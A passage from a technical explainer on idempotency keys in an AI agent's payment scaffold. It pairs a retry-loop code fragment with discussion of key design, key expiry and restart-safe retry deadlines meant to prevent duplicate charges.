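    key = "invoice-" + invoice.id          # the same on every attempt
    while budget > 0:
        budget = budget - 1
        result = charge(invoice.customer, invoice.amount, key)
        if result == "ok":
            return "paid"
    return "unknown"
```

Every request to pay invoice 17 now carries the same key, so the customer pays at most once, whatever the model outputs. The key doesn't prevent the model from outputting a wrong amount, so the customer and the amount come from the stored invoice. When the budget runs out, the function returns "unknown" rather than "failed", because the last request may still go through.

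The key has to identify the payment, not the attempt. Mansoor and colleagues build their key from the agent, the action, its contents and a block of time. If the model repeats the call in a later block, the key changes and no longer prevents a duplicate payment. If a customer owes the same amount twice within one block, the second payment never happens.

Keys also expire. In Liu and colleagues' test, the service keeps them for 24 hours, and a retry after that could pay again. So the scaffold needs a retry deadline shorter than this period, and the deadline has to survive a restart. A scaffold that crashes on Friday and resumes on Monday must look up the payment or ask a person before it sends anything.
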